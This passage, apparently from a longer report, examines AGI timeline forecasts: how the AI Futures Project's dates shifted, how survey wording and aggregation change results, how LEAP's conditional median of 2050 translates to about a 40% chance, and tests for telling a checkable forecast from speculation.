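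AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent predictions, gives the optimists a much worse score. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The website marked the other four as missed: Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

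Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring rule, since Todd counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a near miss and the website counts it as a failure. The choice of predictions also matters, because the website picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Five predictions are also too few to support a percentage. Todd relied mainly on test scores and revenue, which rose quickly during this period, but agrees that forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment by now.

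His results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated recent technical progress, but weaker evidence about who forecasts best. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will score well during eighteen months of fast progress, whether or not they understand its causes, but would have scored badly in the 1970s.

### How AI Futures' dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the group's forecasters have changed their minds. It gives the years by which two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, thought AGI was 50% likely. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

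| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 in July |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Several newspapers later reported that the forecasters had pushed back their date, but most of the reports wrongly compared a mode with a median. The scenario used the mode, the year the forecasters thought most likely. The later figure was a median, the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. Someone can think 2027 is the most likely single year, with a 15% chance, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2030. The forecasters'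 medians did move about two to four years later during 2025, but they were already past 2027 to begin with.

Most of this delay came from a change in the group's model, which now assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding. The change moved the forecast date for fully automated coding back by three to five years, and the group said it mattered more than any new evidence about AI.

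*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then brought forward the dates for AI that could replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had new measurements from METR, and they now thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had previously estimated.

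Kokotajlo also changed his estimate of how capable a model must be to replace the engineers, which nobody had measured. He had assumed it would need an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The difference is about 1.6 doublings (log<sub>2</sub> 3), so at four months per doubling, the new assumption alone brings the date forward by about six months, or roughly a third of his total change.

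By August the two medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Lifland and colleagues said their forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as technically feasible. In November, they moved their dates earlier again because of METR's report on Anthropic. In less than two years, Kokotajlo's date had moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then most of the way back.

It is reasonable to change a forecast in response to evidence. But a date that has moved by three years in each direction within two years is likely to move again, so it is best treated as uncertain by at least three years either way.

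### Current forecasts and what they mean

The main forecasts quoted in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they are about different machines. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, the question about the "first general AI system" requires one system to pass several specific tests.

| Forecast | When people answered | What has to exist | Date of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
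| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | A system that passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well in tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |

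Metaculus also asks about a "weakly general" system, which must pass a shorter Turing test and two written tests, and succeed at a video game. The median forecast for such a system is August 2028. The AI Impacts definition covers physical work too, so it may require good robots as well as good software.

The AI Impacts sample has known gaps. The organisers emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and about 10% replied. Portfolio reports that 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

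Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% thought that it would need a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists or will within five years. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. The survey is small, but it shows that researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't always think it is far away.

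### What a median of 2050 means

The LEAP figure is easy to misread. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the panel answered two questions. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

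The expert panel gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050, although a reader who sees only "median 2050" would probably assume 50%. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which become 20% and 60% when multiplied by 0.8. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, in about 2057 if the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

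The calculation is approximate because it multiplies two medians, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Also, the panel was forecasting that more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could come later than the arrival of AGI.

### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts found that the wording of its question changed the forecast by 56 years. Researchers asked about tasks gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do all of them better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about occupations, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The organisers do not know why it was so much later.

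One possible explanation is that "tasks" makes people think of the kind of short exercise AI already does well, while "occupations" makes them think of a nurse or a plumber. Whatever the reason, many of these researchers cannot have had a settled date in mind before they answered the survey.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Researchers can ask for the year in which the chance of human-level AI reaches 50%, or they can name a year and ask for the chance. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers, but the two methods produced very different results in the 2023 survey.

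Analysts then have to turn thousands of answers into one date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that this takes two steps, fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves, and that both involve judgement. Suppose one researcher is certain that AGI will arrive in 2035 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2085. Two defensible ways of combining their forecasts give results 25 years apart. Averaging their dates gives 2060. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2035, because the first researcher puts the chance of AGI by then at 100% and the second puts it at 0%.

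Even the organisers of a survey can misread its results. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario, then corrected this after criticism. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower could still have answered 23% if he expected nearly a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

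### Checking the hardware forecast link by link

The computing-power forecast relies on five claims to get from the price of a chip to a machine that thinks creatively and independently. The evidence is weaker for the later claims, although starting with prices makes the forecast look more objective than a survey.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing became cheaper at a known rate | Measured | Prices and speeds of machines already sold, though the rate varies with the period and the kind of arithmetic |
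| It will continue to do so | Extrapolated | Past trends, including a recent rate based on three years of sales |
| A given speed is enough to match the brain | Assumed | Measured numbers of synapses, combined with guesses about how much computing each one does |
| Enough computing power will produce human-level ability | Partly extrapolated, partly assumed | Measured gains in predicting text, with no known requirement for human-level ability |
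| A machine with that ability will work creatively and independently | Assumed | New proofs by machines, but little evidence that they can choose important problems |

Measurements support the first claim well, but the forecast depends on all five being true. If the other four were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. The 80% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figures. Forecasters have usually allowed for the gap between fast hardware and capable software by adding some years, and Muehlhauser thought that every such adjustment he had seen was based on the forecaster's intuition.

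Extrapolation also becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes, even if the trend continues. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance doubles every 1.4 to 2.3 years. After two years, the shortest doubling time gives a price-performance about 1.5 times as high as the longest does. After 25 years, it gives one about 127 times as high. The same estimate can therefore support a fairly precise forecast for 2028 but only a very rough one for 2051, and the shift from forecast to speculation is gradual.

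The AI Futures Project thinks that brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted AGI in the late 2020s. That now looks far closer to the truth than most people at the time would have expected. Muehlhauser cites a large review of old technology forecasts, which found that extrapolating from measured trends usually worked better than expert judgement.

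This counts in Kurzweil's favour, but it doesn't show that his reasoning was right. Chip prices have fallen more slowly than he predicted, while companies have spent much more on training than his $1,000 computer implied. If AGI does arrive in 2029, these two errors will have partly cancelled out, and forecasters who use his method can't count on that happening again.

### Telling a forecast from speculation

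The cases above suggest four tests:

- **Does it start from a measured quantity?** Moravec had a price curve, so other people could check whether computing was on schedule.
- **Does it state its error?** Kurzweil's 2029 is a single year. The LEAP panel gave a range in which half of the conditional probability lies between 2039 and 2065.
- **Can somebody judge whether it came true?** Turing named a test and a score. Minsky's claim that researchers would largely have solved AI leaves room for argument.
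- **Has anyone scored the forecaster before?** A record shows whether someone tends to be early or late, and it discourages people from forgetting their failures.

A forecast can do well on one test and fail the others. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) discusses the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn with predictions for the next twelve months. Benaich scores the previous year's predictions himself, and counts one as correct only if every condition was met. Of the ten from 2025, he scored two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. This is better practice than most forecasters follow. But the last of his nine new predictions is "AGI 2027", with no definition. Next autumn he could mark it right or wrong depending on what he decides AGI means, so his record of strict scoring is little help with this prediction.

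The AI Futures Project does better, because it uses measurements, gives ranges, and publishes its revisions. It also compares the *AI 2027* scenario with actual events, and in August 2026 it judged that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Its definitions are harder to judge, because nobody can observe whether a company would rather lose its engineers or its AI until the company has to choose. The group also admits that only some of the numbers in its model come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

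The LEAP panel has a precise definition and a stated range, but no measured quantity to calculate 2050 from. Its record is still short. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% chance of completing tasks about 3.4 hours long. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The forecast may still prove close, but the panel had expected most of the year's progress to take much longer than it did.

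The four tests indicate how much a reader could learn from a forecast's result, not whether the forecast will be right. If a forecast with defined terms and a way to measure them fails, people can find out which assumption was mistaken, but they may not agree on whether a forecast like "AGI 2027" has failed.

### Why people still need an estimate

Forecasters often reply that anyone who chooses a career, builds a power station or writes a law that will last for thirty years has to make some assumption about what machines will do in that time. People who decline to forecast usually plan as if little will change, which is itself an unexamined forecast. The AI Futures Project defends its model by arguing that, even where the numbers are guesses, writing them down lets other people see which ones matter and replace those they disagree with.

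Critics of *AI 2027* answer that a detailed model can make guesses look more scientific than they are. They are right, and the newspapers that confused modes with medians showed how easily a range turns into a single date. That is a reason to publish the uncertainty more clearly, but an estimate is still necessary.

An estimate can also be useful without being precise. Suppose preparing for human-level machines costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if they arrive by 2039. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival by then is above 5%. The LEAP experts' answers imply about 20%, and Kokotajlo's imply far more, so both forecasts justify preparing even though they differ greatly on the date. If preparing cost $10 billion instead, the threshold would be 50%, and the choice would depend on which forecast was right.

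Muehlhauser's own estimate in 2015 was a 70% chance that human-level machines would arrive between 10 and 120 years later, a wide range that reflected how little he knew. He was confident that they would not arrive within ten years, and by his demanding definition they did not. The range was too wide to plan around, but it was enough to justify studying the subject before the machines existed.
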